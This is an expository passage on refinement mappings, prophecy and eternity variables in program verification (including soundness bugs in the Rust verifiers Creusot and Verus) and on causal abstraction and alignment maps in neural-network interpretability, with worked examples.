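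A proof must still handle wrong predictions. If the predicted and actual values differ when the program resolves a prophecy, that case matches no real execution and the proof can discard it. But the proof cannot discard it any earlier, even if the predictions are obviously absurd. A proof in Vafeiadis's 2008 thesis fails for this reason. It concerns RDCSS, an operation that updates one memory location if that location and another both hold expected values. Several threads may race to complete the same operation, which takes effect when the eventual winner reads the second location, before anyone can know which thread will win.

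Vafeiadis gave each thread its own prediction of whether it would win. Two threads could both be predicted to win, and the proof would then have needed the operation to take effect twice. Jung and colleagues reported the flaw, and Vafeiadis confirmed it. Their own proof uses a single prophecy for each operation, which lists the threads in the order they will attempt the final update. The first thread on the list is the only winner.

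### When ghost code reads the future

Verifiers for the Rust programming language use predictions for a more routine purpose. A mutable borrow in Rust is a temporary, exclusive permission to change a value that belongs to another variable. The verifier Creusot represents the borrow by its current value and a prediction of the last value the program will write through it. When the borrow ends, Creusot assumes that the two are equal. This lets it relate the borrow to the original variable from the start, without tracking pointers through memory.

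The compiler prevents ordinary Rust code from using a variable while it is borrowed, but Creusot's ghost code was exempt from that check. Stolz (2023), in *Type Invariants and Ghost Code in Rust Verification with Creusot*, showed that this made the tool unsound. In one example, the program borrows a ghost variable *x* that starts as "true". Ghost code then reads the predicted final value, negates it and writes the result through the borrow. When the borrow ends, Creusot assumes that the current and final values are equal and concludes that *x* = not *x*.

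The usual restrictions on ghost code do not exclude this program. The ghost code terminates and changes only ghost data, so erasing it has no effect on the real computation. But the predicted value depends on the prediction. If the prediction is "true", the program writes "false", and vice versa. Neither prediction can be correct, so the proof applies to none of the program's executions, and the verifier can prove anything about the program. The Lamport and Merz rule prevents this because the original behavior is fixed before anyone chooses the predictions.

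To fix this, Stolz forbade ghost code from reading final values or using borrowed variables. Contracts and assertions may still refer to final values, because the program cannot store their results.

A program could also read a prediction less directly, by comparing two borrows. Suppose it keeps a ghost copy of an old borrow of *x* whose current and final values were both "true", then makes a new borrow of *x* whose current value is also "true". The two borrows are equal exactly when the new one's final value is "true", so comparing them reveals that value. If ghost code then writes "true" when the borrows differ and "false" when they are equal, the final value again contradicts the prediction. Stolz proposed adding a third component to each borrow so that such a comparison would not reveal the prediction, but had not implemented this by November 2023.

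Creusot's *Mutable borrows* describes a fix of this kind, in which each new borrow gets a unique identifier. With these identifiers, Creusot could no longer prove that a function that returns the borrow it receives has a result equal to its argument, because such a function creates a new borrow just before returning. Creusot now lets the new borrow inherit the old identifier if the old borrow's final value depends only on the new one. Creusot's *Logic functions* adds that a function used in specifications must be marked "prophetic" if it reads a final value, and that ghost code may not call such functions. According to a 2024 copy of the page, the tool did not yet enforce this ban.

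These problems arose even though *RustHornBelt* (Matsushita, Denis and colleagues) had proved that representing borrows by predictions is sound. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules in that proof allow only a few carefully designed uses of predictions, so ghost code cannot compute with them freely. Verus, another Rust verifier, has a ghost type whose values can come from any specification expression. If its developers added predictions for borrows without further restrictions, a program could borrow a ghost variable, add 1 to its predicted final value and write back the result. The verifier would then prove that the variable equals itself plus 1.

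Hance and colleagues avoid this by separating each prediction from its value. In their model, a borrow contains the current value and the name of a prophecy variable, and a separate table lists the value each name stands for. Specifications may use the table, but the operation that creates ghost values may not. They proved this design sound with a proof assistant. In Verus, final(*x*) now denotes the value behind a mutable reference when a function ends.

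Verus also has a library of explicit prophecy variables, similar to those in Iris. According to Verus' *vstd/proph.rs*, only executable code can resolve one of these variables, and the value it supplies may not contain ghost data, so that value cannot depend on the prediction. The file supports this rule with an informal argument based on the work of Jung and colleagues. The computer-checked proof by Hance and colleagues covers a simplified model of Verus but not the tool's code, including the part that erases ghost code before compilation.

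## When a refinement mapping is bound to exist

A verifier who has tried history variables, prophecy variables and added stuttering steps without finding a refinement mapping may not know whether to keep looking. The system might violate its specification, or it might be correct but need a kind of auxiliary variable that nobody has invented yet.

According to the blog Surfing Complexity (2024), people once believed that a refinement mapping could always prove that one specification implements another, until Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing published a queue algorithm for which this was impossible. Abadi and Lamport say the first example they saw in which history variables were not enough came from Herlihy and Wing. Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables and proved a completeness theorem, which guarantees that history and prophecy variables together are enough under three conditions.

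### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that one specification, the implementation, implements another. Abadi and Lamport assume that:

- the implementation is machine closed
- the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism
- the specification is internally continuous

A verifier can then add a history variable to the implementation, followed by a prophecy variable, in such a way that a refinement mapping to the specification exists. (Their prophecy variables can also add stuttering steps.)

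**Machine closure**, the guarantee that every finite run of allowed steps can be extended to a behavior that meets the whole specification, fails if designers move a restriction on steps into the specification's other requirements. Suppose an hour clock's step condition lets hr change to any hour, while a separate requirement makes hr advance only by one. This specification allows the same behaviors as the ordinary hour clock, so it implements that clock. But its step condition allows a step from 3 to 9, and no refinement mapping that leaves hr unchanged can send that step to one the ordinary clock allows. Adding an auxiliary variable cannot remove the step, because AV2 requires auxiliary variables to preserve every behavior that meets the conditions on the initial state and on steps.

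**Finite invisible nondeterminism** means that any finite portion of a visible behavior is compatible with only finitely many sequences of internal states, ignoring stuttering. A counter with a hidden budget lacks this property. Its budget starts at any natural number and falls by 1 each time the visible count rises by 1, so a count of 0 is compatible with infinitely many budgets. A plain counter that must eventually stop has the same visible behaviors. To map it to the budget counter, a verifier would have to predict the budget, and the original rule for prophecy variables allows only finitely many predictions in each state.

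That rule keeps countdowns from excluding endless behaviors, but a countdown would exclude nothing here, since the plain counter has to stop anyway. Abadi and Lamport considered relaxing their rule to admit such cases, by requiring only that the added variable leave the visible behaviors unchanged. But the verifier would then have to prove the same type of claim that the mapping was supposed to establish.

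**Internal continuity** means that we can detect any behavior a specification excludes by looking at the behavior's visible part, which may be infinite, and some finite portion of the whole behavior. For example, a counter lacks this property if it has a hidden variable *b* that never changes and must be true if the counter eventually stops and false if it runs forever. The specification excludes the behavior in which *b* is true and the counter never stops. We can't detect this from the visible part, because the same counting is allowed when *b* is false, or from any finite portion, because the counter could still stop later.

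A plain counter that may stop or run forever has the same visible behaviors as the specification, but no prophecy variable of the original kind yields a refinement mapping. For every number *k*, some augmented run stops at *k*, and the mapping must set *b* to "true" in all of that run's states. A prophecy variable of this kind allows only finitely many predictions per state, so by the reasoning behind König's lemma there is an endless augmented run whose every finite prefix also begins a run that stops. The mapping depends only on the current state, so it sets *b* to "true" throughout the endless run, which the specification forbids.

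Designers can repair this specification without changing what an observer can see by dropping the requirement that connects *b* to stopping. Specifications that only forbid bad events are always internally continuous. Abadi and Lamport showed that, for such specifications, designers can also always meet the other two conditions by writing both specifications in a suitable form.

In the proof, the history variable records the whole run so far, and the prophecy variable holds a finite run of the specification that looks the same from outside. The mapping returns the last state of that finite run. Machine closure ensures that every recorded history is the beginning of a complete behavior, so recording it never blocks a step. Finite invisible nondeterminism keeps the number of candidate runs finite, and internal continuity ensures that the specification allows the infinite run assembled from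 these finite runs.

### A counter with a budget

The finiteness condition can be an obstacle. Hesselink (2005), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, gives the example of predicting a transaction's sequence number in a database. The prediction has infinitely many possible values unless the specification limits how many transactions the database may ever process, and no designer would want such a limit.

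Hesselink's alternative is the eternity variable, which receives a value before the run begins and never changes. Lamport and Merz use essentially the same device under the name "prophecy constant", and they apply it to the two counters that the 1988 theorem could not handle. The plain counter has one variable, *x*, which starts at 0. Its step condition is

*x*′ = *x* + 1,

and a separate requirement is that *x* eventually stop changing. The budget counter also starts with *x* at 0, and its internal variable *y* starts at any natural number. A step requires

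*y* > 0, *x*′ = *x* + 1 and *y*′ = *y* − 1.

In one direction, the mapping just discards *y*. The budget counter always stops, because *y* cannot keep falling forever.

In the other direction, the mapping has to supply *y*, and no function of *x* can do this correctly. Suppose the function gives *y* = 5 when *x* = 0. Each step of the plain counter changes *x*, so it must map to a real step of the budget counter, which lowers *y* by 1. When *x* reaches 5, *y* is 0 and the budget counter must stop, but the plain counter's step condition still allows a step to 6. The same problem arises for any other starting value of *y*. A history variable would not help, because the right budget depends on future steps.

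Now let *n* be a constant such that *x* never exceeds *n* in the run under consideration, and set *y* = *n* − *x*. With *n* = 5, the values are:

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 5 − *x* | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each step adds 1 to *x* and so takes 1 from 5 − *x*. Because *x* is at most 5 after a step, it was at most 4 before, so *y* was greater than 0, as the budget counter requires. Once *x* is 5, only stuttering steps are possible.

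The bound need not be tight. A run that stops at 3 also stays at or below 5 and ends with 2 left in the budget. This is allowed because the budget counter doesn't have to reach zero. A run that reaches 8 needs a larger constant.

The plain counter eventually stops, so each of its behaviors has some bound. The verifier can call this bound *n* without choosing a value for it, assume nothing else about it, and prove that the mapping works. This is ordinary mathematical reasoning from "there is a number such that", so Lamport and Merz need no new proof rule. One can think of the result as a separate mapping for every *n*, or as one mapping that uses a prediction about the whole run.

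A simpler soundness condition still applies. Hesselink requires the verifier to state which values of the constant are compatible with which states, and to prove that every behavior has at least one value compatible with all of its states. For the counter, *n* is compatible with *x* if *x* ≤ *n*. If the counter could run forever, no *n* would be compatible with every state of that behavior, and the verifier could not complete the proof. As with prophecy variables, wrong predictions do not affect soundness as long as each behavior has a correct one.

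### Naming the whole run

The constant does not have to be a number. In the general proof, which Lamport and Merz adapted from Hesselink's, it is an entire run:

1. Let the constant σ be a complete behavior of the implementation, and write σ[*i*] for its *i*-th state.
2. Add a history variable *h* that starts at 1 and increases by 1 at each step, and require the current state always to equal σ[*h*].
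3. Because the implementation implements the specification, the specification allows a behavior that looks the same as σ from outside. Choose one and call it *f*(σ).
4. Map the current state to *f*(σ)[*h*], the state at the same position in the specification's run.

Step 2 excludes no behavior, since every behavior is compatible with the constant that names it. The mapping then meets all the conditions for a refinement mapping almost automatically. It sends the first state to the first state of *f*(σ), which is a valid initial state. It sends the step from position *h* to position *h* + 1 to the corresponding step of *f*(σ), which the specification allows because *f*(σ) is one of its behaviors. The external variables agree because we chose *f*(σ) to match σ. Long-run requirements hold because the image of the whole run is *f*(σ).

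Suppose the plain counter goes from 0 to 3 and stops. One suitable run of the budget counter has the states (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), written as (*x*, *y*). When *h* is 3, the plain counter is at 2, and the mapping looks up the third entry and returns (2, 1).

Two details complicate the general case. First, the two runs may take different numbers of steps between visible changes, so Lamport and Merz add stuttering steps to line them up. Second, the implementation may halt while the specification still has internal steps to take. Lamport and Merz handle this by adding a variable that keeps changing forever. Hesselink instead assumes that whenever the implementation may stop, the specification may stop at the matching point. An earlier version of Hesselink's paper lacked this assumption, and its completeness theorem was wrong. Hesselink noticed the error only after that version had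 been printed in the conference proceedings.

Abadi and Lamport's three conditions are no longer needed. The hour clock with the loose step condition is not a problem, because σ is a complete behavior that meets every requirement, and no such behavior jumps from 3 to 9. σ determines whether a counter will ever stop, so the mapping can set *b* correctly from the start. There can be infinitely many possible constants, because the proof never has to work backwards from the end of a run.

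Lamport and Merz do not recommend proving anything this way. To write down this mapping, a verifier would need to know *f*(σ) for every σ, and so would already have matched every behavior of the implementation with one of the specification's, which is the work refinement mappings are meant to avoid. In their view, the construction merely puts "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". Its states would also be impossibly complex for a model checker. Practical proofs, like the one for the memory snapshot, nearly always need repeated predictions, and a prophecy variable can make these one at a time.

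Abadi and Lamport noticed a similar shortcut in 1988. They could drop the two conditions on the specification by storing one of its complete runs, and a position in that run, in the augmented state. They judged the result to be "of little practical value" and did not write out the proof.

### What the existence of a mapping establishes

The proof assumes that one system implements the other, which guarantees that *f*(σ) exists. The remaining steps are just counting and looking up entries. The proof does not depend on how the implementation produces its visible behavior or what its internal variables hold.

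Conversely, if a mapping exists after a sound addition of auxiliary variables, the implementation implements the specification. So when the verifier may use any sound auxiliary variables, the mere existence of a mapping is equivalent to the claim about visible behavior and gives no further information about the system's internals.

Hesselink proves a similar equivalence for simulations, which are relations between the states of two systems rather than functions. A relation is a simulation if, for every behavior of the first system, the second has a behavior whose states are related to the first's at each position. Leaving aside differences in stuttering, one system implements another exactly when there is a simulation that relates only states that look the same from outside. To prove that such a simulation exists, Hesselink relates every pair of states that look the same. For the two counters,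 this relates a plain count of 2 to a count of 2 with any budget. Hesselink notes that the mere existence of a simulation "does not imply much", and that a smaller relation carries more information.

Two specifications with the same visible behavior therefore also map to each other, whatever each of them stores, because each implements the other and the theorem applies in both directions. The two averaging machines are one such pair. Abadi and Lamport describe another, in which both systems display ten arbitrarily chosen values in sequence. The first system chooses all ten before it displays any, while the second has no internal state and chooses each value as it displays it. A verifier can map the first to the second by discarding the stored values. To map the second to the first, the verifier can introduce a constant, separate from the second system itself, that lists the ten values it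 will display, and map this constant to the first system's stored list.

A variant of another of their examples shows the same thing with a history variable. A light that alternates between 0 and 1 has the same visible behavior as a three-bit clock that displays only its lowest bit, although the light has two states and the clock has eight. The verifier adds a history variable that repeatedly counts from 0 to 7, and maps the light to a clock showing that count. This is a sound proof that the light implements the clock, even though the light only alternates and the history variable supplies the other two bits of the count.

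These results depend on comparing systems by their complete visible behaviors. Manolios proved that refinement maps always exist, without any of Abadi and Lamport's conditions, in a branching-time framework, which also considers the ways a system could continue from each state. The late chooser would fail this stricter comparison. After displaying its first value, it can still display anything next, whereas the early chooser's choice is already made, so it cannot match every continuation.

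### Why verifiers wanted this theorem

Abadi and Lamport presented their theorem at the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, which gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award in 2008. Verifiers regard the lack of a refinement mapping for a correct system as a defect in the proof method. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, auxiliary variables can always repair this defect. It also helps that the mapping allows internal variables to differ, since engineers want to be free to replace a long list of inputs with a total and a count.

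The theorem guarantees a mapping only for correct systems, and correctness is what the verifier set out to establish, so the theorem does not make the test easier for a faulty system to pass. If an averaging machine sometimes outputs the wrong number, no sound auxiliary variable will produce a mapping from it to the specification, because such a mapping would prove that the wrong output is allowed.

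The theorem does not show how to find a usable mapping. Surfing Complexity recounts its author's trouble applying prophecy variables to Herlihy and Wing's queue, which led to a question to Lamport at a conference in 2021. Lamport and Merz suggest using an intermediate specification that keeps the queued items only partially ordered, and adding a prophecy variable that predicts the order in which they will leave. Someone has to devise such an intermediate step for each new algorithm. Once the mapping is written down, other people can check it one step at a time and learn from it that the system's visible behavior is correct. Interpretability researchers already know the network's outputs, so the corresponding theorem of Sutter and colleagues is much less welcome to them.

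## Alignment maps between a network and an algorithm

A refinement mapping only has to hold when nobody interferes with the system. Interpretability researchers also require that, when someone changes a value inside the network, the algorithm still predicts the output correctly. They express this requirement as an equation, and the earliest version was too permissive.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H, and give each a list of allowed interventions. H is an exact transformation of L if there is a function τ from L's states to H's states, and a function ω from L's allowed interventions to H's, such that for every allowed intervention *i* on L,

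τ(result of running L under *i*) = result of running H under ω(*i*).

Intervening on L and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running H under the translated intervention. ω must also cover all of H's allowed interventions, and if one intervention on L includes another, the same must be true of their counterparts on H. Rubenstein and colleagues' models have random inputs, so their equation compares probability distributions. For the networks considered here, comparing single runs is enough.

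Their example of a failed transformation is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that raised or lowered it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease. In a model that contains only the total, both diets are the same intervention, so the model must be wrong about the effect of at least one.

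### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the equation can hold between unrelated models. For any two models, each with one fixed input and no interventions allowed, τ can map every state of one to the single state that the other ends up in. The equation then holds, and it holds in the other direction too. They therefore require a match for every probability distribution over L's inputs, so that nobody can obtain a fit by choosing a convenient distribution.

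Another loophole comes from choosing ω separately from τ. Suppose two models both have variables X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. In one model X2 copies X1, while in the other X2 has its own input and X1 has no effect on it. The copying model allows only interventions on X1, and the other allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", all the results agree, although the models disagree about whether X1 affects X2. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention on L corresponds to one on H only if τ maps the states consistent with the values fixed in L exactly onto the states consistent with the values fixed in H. In the example, "set X1 to 1" can then correspond only to "set X1 to 1".

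H may also contain parts that L does not constrain. For example, if H has a switch that makes it behave like L when on and arbitrarily when off, and τ maps every state of L to a state of H with the switch on, the equation holds however H behaves with the switch off. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring τ to reach every state of H. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also argues that exact transformation can be too weak, and gives a case in which it still holds after a causal link disappears from the simpler model.

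A model that meets the repaired conditions is a τ-abstraction, and it is a strong one if every possible intervention on H has a counterpart in L. A τ-abstraction can fail to be strong for a harmless reason. Suppose L is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and H has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper half is all black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. An intervention on H that sets the upper count to 5,000 and the left count below 2,500 therefore has no counterpart in L.

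### Separate neurons for separate variables

Constructive abstraction rules out this kind of overlap. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is a strong abstraction and L's variables can be divided into separate groups, one for each variable of H, so that each H variable's value depends only on its own group. An extra group may hold variables that H ignores. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Beckers and Halpern conjectured, in effect, that every strong abstraction is constructive.

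The hand-built network for comparing two pairs meets this definition. The algorithm is the circuit with variables B1 and B2, which indicate whether each pair matches. B1's group is the first two activations of the first hidden state, and B2's is the other two. The second hidden state belongs to the ignored group. Its four activations are d₁ − d₂, d₂ − d₁, d₁ and d₂, with negative values set to 0, and the output layer weights them by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99.

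The base input is 1, 0, 1, 0, where neither pair matches, and the source input is 1, 1, 0, 0, where both match. The intervention changes only B1's group.

| Run | First hidden state | Second hidden state | Weighted sum | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with B1's group from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

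The circuit predicts the same result. In the base run, B1 and B2 are both 0, so C is 1. Changing B1 to 1 makes them differ, so C becomes 0.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues, gives the last two output weights as 0.99, which must be a misprint for −0.99. With positive weights, the base run would output 1.98, which counts as C = 0, and the network would give C = 1 only when both pairs match. In the larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*, also by Geiger and colleagues, the output formula subtracts both terms.

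*Causal Abstraction* also explains how to decide which activations stand for which value. The researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same input and pairs the activations in a variable's group with the value the variable takes. In the hand-built network, (0, 0) stands for B1 = 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for B1 = 0. If two inputs give the same activations but different values, the abstraction fails. Activations that no input produces, such as (1, 1), get no value. Beckers and Halpern's original definition is stricter because it requires a value for every possible setting of a group.

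### Encode, replace, decode

Grouping neurons does not work if each neuron carries part of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates the input vector by 20 degrees to get its hidden state. It outputs "true" if the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm copies the inputs into variables V1 and V2 and returns "true" if both are 1.

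Suppose a researcher assigns V1 to the first neuron and V2 to the second. With 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 1 as the source, copying V1's value from the source run into the base run should change the output to "true". But the first neuron's activation on the source is 0.60 and the second neuron's on the base is 0.94. They add up to only 1.54, so the output remains "false". The assignment fails even though the network has both inputs available.

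An alignment map solves the problem by undoing the rotation before the exchange and restoring it afterwards:

1. Run the network on both inputs as far as the hidden layer. The base gives −0.34, 0.94 and the source gives 0.60, 1.28.
2. Encode both hidden states by rotating them back 20 degrees. They become 0, 1 and 1, 1.
3. Replace the base's first coordinate, which now belongs to V1, with the source's. The result is 1, 1.
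4. Decode by rotating forward again, which gives the hidden state 0.60, 1.28.
5. Run the remaining layers. The activations add up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

The researcher replaced one coordinate, but decoding changed both neurons.

In general, let φ be any invertible function on a layer's hidden states. An intervention encodes the base and source states with φ, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and applies the inverse of φ to the result. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if some choice of φ for each layer makes it a constructive abstraction of the re-encoded network. Sutter and colleagues add that the input and output must keep their ordinary meaning, so φ can re-encode only the hidden layers between them. In practice, researchers also restrict the replacement values to those that some input produces, either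 directly or after earlier interventions of the same kind. The definition does not limit how complicated φ may be, and Sutter and colleagues use this freedom in their theorem.

### Training and scoring the map

In the "and" network, we know the right rotation because we know the weights. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns φ by gradient descent. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates to give each variable. The search then repeats the following steps:

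1. Pick a base input, one or more source inputs, and the variables to exchange.
2. Make the exchange in the algorithm and record its output, *y*.
3. Make the corresponding exchange in the network, using the current φ, and record the probability *p* that the network gives to *y*.
4. Adjust φ to reduce −log *p*.

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. In the original method, φ is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function would work in principle, but that non-linear ones are harder to implement efficiently. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

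The search uses only the final output as its training signal, with no target values for B1 or V1 in the hidden states. Researchers usually take a good fit to the final output as sufficient evidence for the abstraction.

Interchange-intervention accuracy measures this fit as the share of interventions after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. The "and" network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 combinations of a base and a source when intervening only on V1. The rotation gets all 16 right. Assigning V1 to the first neuron gets 15 right, or 94%, failing only in the case above, even though this assignment mixes up the two inputs. A score means little without a baseline, since a network that always answered "false" would score 75% here because the algorithm predicts "true" in only four of the 16 cases.

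Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks they had trained to compare two pairs of objects, where chance is about 50%. They tried three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes whether each pair matches, one computes this only for the left pair, and one merely stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the work to the last step. In a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the accuracies were:

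| Algorithm's variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training interventions, whereas Sutter and colleagues score the map on held-out interventions. For the algorithm with both comparisons, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60% in the first layer, so the rotation made a large difference. The algorithm with the left pair alone is the same algorithm with one variable left out, so its high score does not conflict with the result for both comparisons.

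A coordinate that seems to hold a relation might instead hold the objects being compared. To check, Geiger and colleagues looked for the first object's identity inside the coordinates for the left pair's relation. They found it with only 51% accuracy, and concluded that the network stores the relation itself. They also ran the check on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Some coordinates appeared to hold whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and gave 100% accuracy. But a search inside them recovered the individual words with up to 98% accuracy, so the supposed relation was really two words stored together.

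Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the pairs task. The search could raise the accuracy only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, and not in small networks. They read these results as a sign that the search cannot create new behavior out of random structure. But the result in large networks also shows that even a rotation can partly fit an algorithm to a network that has not learned the task, if the hidden layer has enough coordinates.

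### One circuit re-encoded as another

A rotation is a fairly mild re-encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard's other circuit for the pairs task, where D1 says whether the first pair matches and C copies the final answer from D2, shows what a less mild one can do. Call it the D circuit, and the one with B1 and B2 the B circuit. Now re-encode D1 and D2 by keeping D1 as the first coordinate and making the second coordinate 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise:

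| D1 | D2 | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rows have four different codes, so the map is invertible. The new coordinates are B1 and B2. D2 encodes whether the two pairs are alike, so we can compare it with D1 to find whether the second pair matches. We recover D2 by checking whether the two coordinates are equal, which is how the B circuit computes C, so the re-encoded D circuit is the B circuit.

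With the same two inputs used for the hand-built network, the base (1, 0, 1, 0) gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, and the source (1, 1, 0, 0) gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 1. Without re-encoding, copying D1 from the source leaves C at 1. With re-encoding, the base becomes (0, 0) and the source becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0), which decodes to D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so C changes to 0, as in the hand-built network. Over all inputs, exchanges of B1 match the B circuit's predictions 50% of the time when B1 is assigned directly to D1 and 100% of the time with the re-encoding.

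The D circuit never uses D1. The map compares D1 with D2 during encoding, and during decoding it changes D2 to suit the new value of D1. The map therefore performs much of the B circuit's computation. No linear map could do this, because raising D1 from 0 to 1 raises the second coordinate when D2 is 1 and lowers it when D2 is 0.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, considered re-encodings of coordinates that are divided into fixed groups. They proved that a re-encoding preserves every constructive abstraction based on those groups only if it re-encodes each group separately, apart from reordering coordinates. Any other re-encoding breaks at least one such abstraction, although it may leave others intact. The map from the D circuit to the B circuit mixes D1 with D2, but the 20-degree rotation must also mix neurons because the information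 about each input is spread over both. Requiring maps to keep groups separate would therefore exclude the useful rotation as well as the suspicious re-encoding.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the D circuit does not really run the B circuit's algorithm. But they are inclined to say that it does, in a minimal sense, because the re-encoding gives a researcher complete control over the output in the B circuit's terms. They think the intuition is about explanation, and that an algorithm can fit a system in this minimal sense without explaining much about it.

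## Why an unrestricted map fits any suitable algorithm to a network

The map from the D circuit to the B circuit is one case of a general result that Sutter and colleagues proved. If researchers accept any invertible map, a network fits every algorithm that gives the same outputs and is small enough, even if the network and the algorithm are less similar than these two circuits.

### The theorem

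For the restricted exchanges that researchers use in practice, where every replacement value comes from real inputs, Theorem 1 states that an algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer (input-injectivity).
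3. In every layer, for each possible output, some hidden state makes the later layers give that output a higher probability than any other (strict output-surjectivity).
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, a variable that depends on another goes in a later layer, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. The network solves the task, so its most probable output is correct for every input.

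The algorithm must solve the same task as the network, so it must give the same output for every input. An algorithm for "and", for example, does not fit a network that computes "or". The algorithm must also be small enough for the network. If it computes eight intermediate values one after another, the network needs at least eight hidden layers. The summary in Sutter and colleagues' abstract, that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm" under reasonable assumptions, is therefore too broad. Geiger and colleagues include both conditions in their explanation of the theorem, and add that the functions between layers should be roughly bijective, so that each hidden state in one layer corresponds to exactly one in the next.

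### Sixteen combinations

A small example shows how the proof works. Exclusive-or takes two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11) and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The algorithm stores the first bit in a variable V, then compares V with the second bit. If the base input is 01 and the source input is 11, copying V from the source changes V from 0 to 1. The base's second bit is also 1, so the algorithm outputs 0.

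Suppose instead that the network has already computed the answer when it reaches a hidden layer of two neurons. The first neuron holds the answer and the second holds the second bit. The last layer ignores the second neuron and outputs 1 if the first is above 0.5. Neither neuron holds the first bit, and the network compares nothing after this layer.

The alignment map re-encodes each hidden state as two new coordinates. The first belongs to V and the second is unused. We number the inputs from 1 to 4 and put the input's number in both coordinates:

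| Input | Hidden state | New coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 0, 1 | 4, 4 | 0 |

Either coordinate now identifies the input, so the first coordinate determines V, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 2, and 1 for inputs 3 and 4.

An exchange takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In four of them, the source and the base are the same input, so the hidden state is reachable. In the other 12, the two coordinates name different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run. The algorithm requires the following outputs, with the reachable cases in bold:

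| | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 00 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base 01 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Base 10 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Base 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

We can decode the 12 unreachable combinations as any hidden states that are not already in use. For example, we can put the required output in the first neuron and the two coordinates, written side by side as a two-digit number, in the second. With base 01 and source 11, the combination is 4, 2 and the required output is 0, so it decodes to the hidden state 0, 42. The last layer reads the 0 and outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. The 42 doesn't affect the output, but it keeps the map invertible by ensuring that no two combinations share a hidden state. The same method works for the other 11 combinations, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%.

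To complete the map, we have to give coordinates to every other hidden state. Nearly all of them can keep their own values as coordinates. The hidden state (4, 2) cannot, because we have already assigned those coordinates to (0, 42), but it can take the coordinates (0, 42) instead.

We compared V with the second bit when we filled in the table of required outputs, and the decoding step looks up the result. The network still never makes that comparison. To fit a rival algorithm that stores the second bit, we would need only a different table. With base 01 and source 11, that algorithm would output 1 because the two second bits are equal, so we would decode 4, 2 as 1, 42. The 12 free cells can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and a map exists for each.

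The location of V is equally arbitrary. Zaghw and colleagues point out that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where the network represents a variable. Here we assigned V to the first coordinate, but the second would have worked as well.

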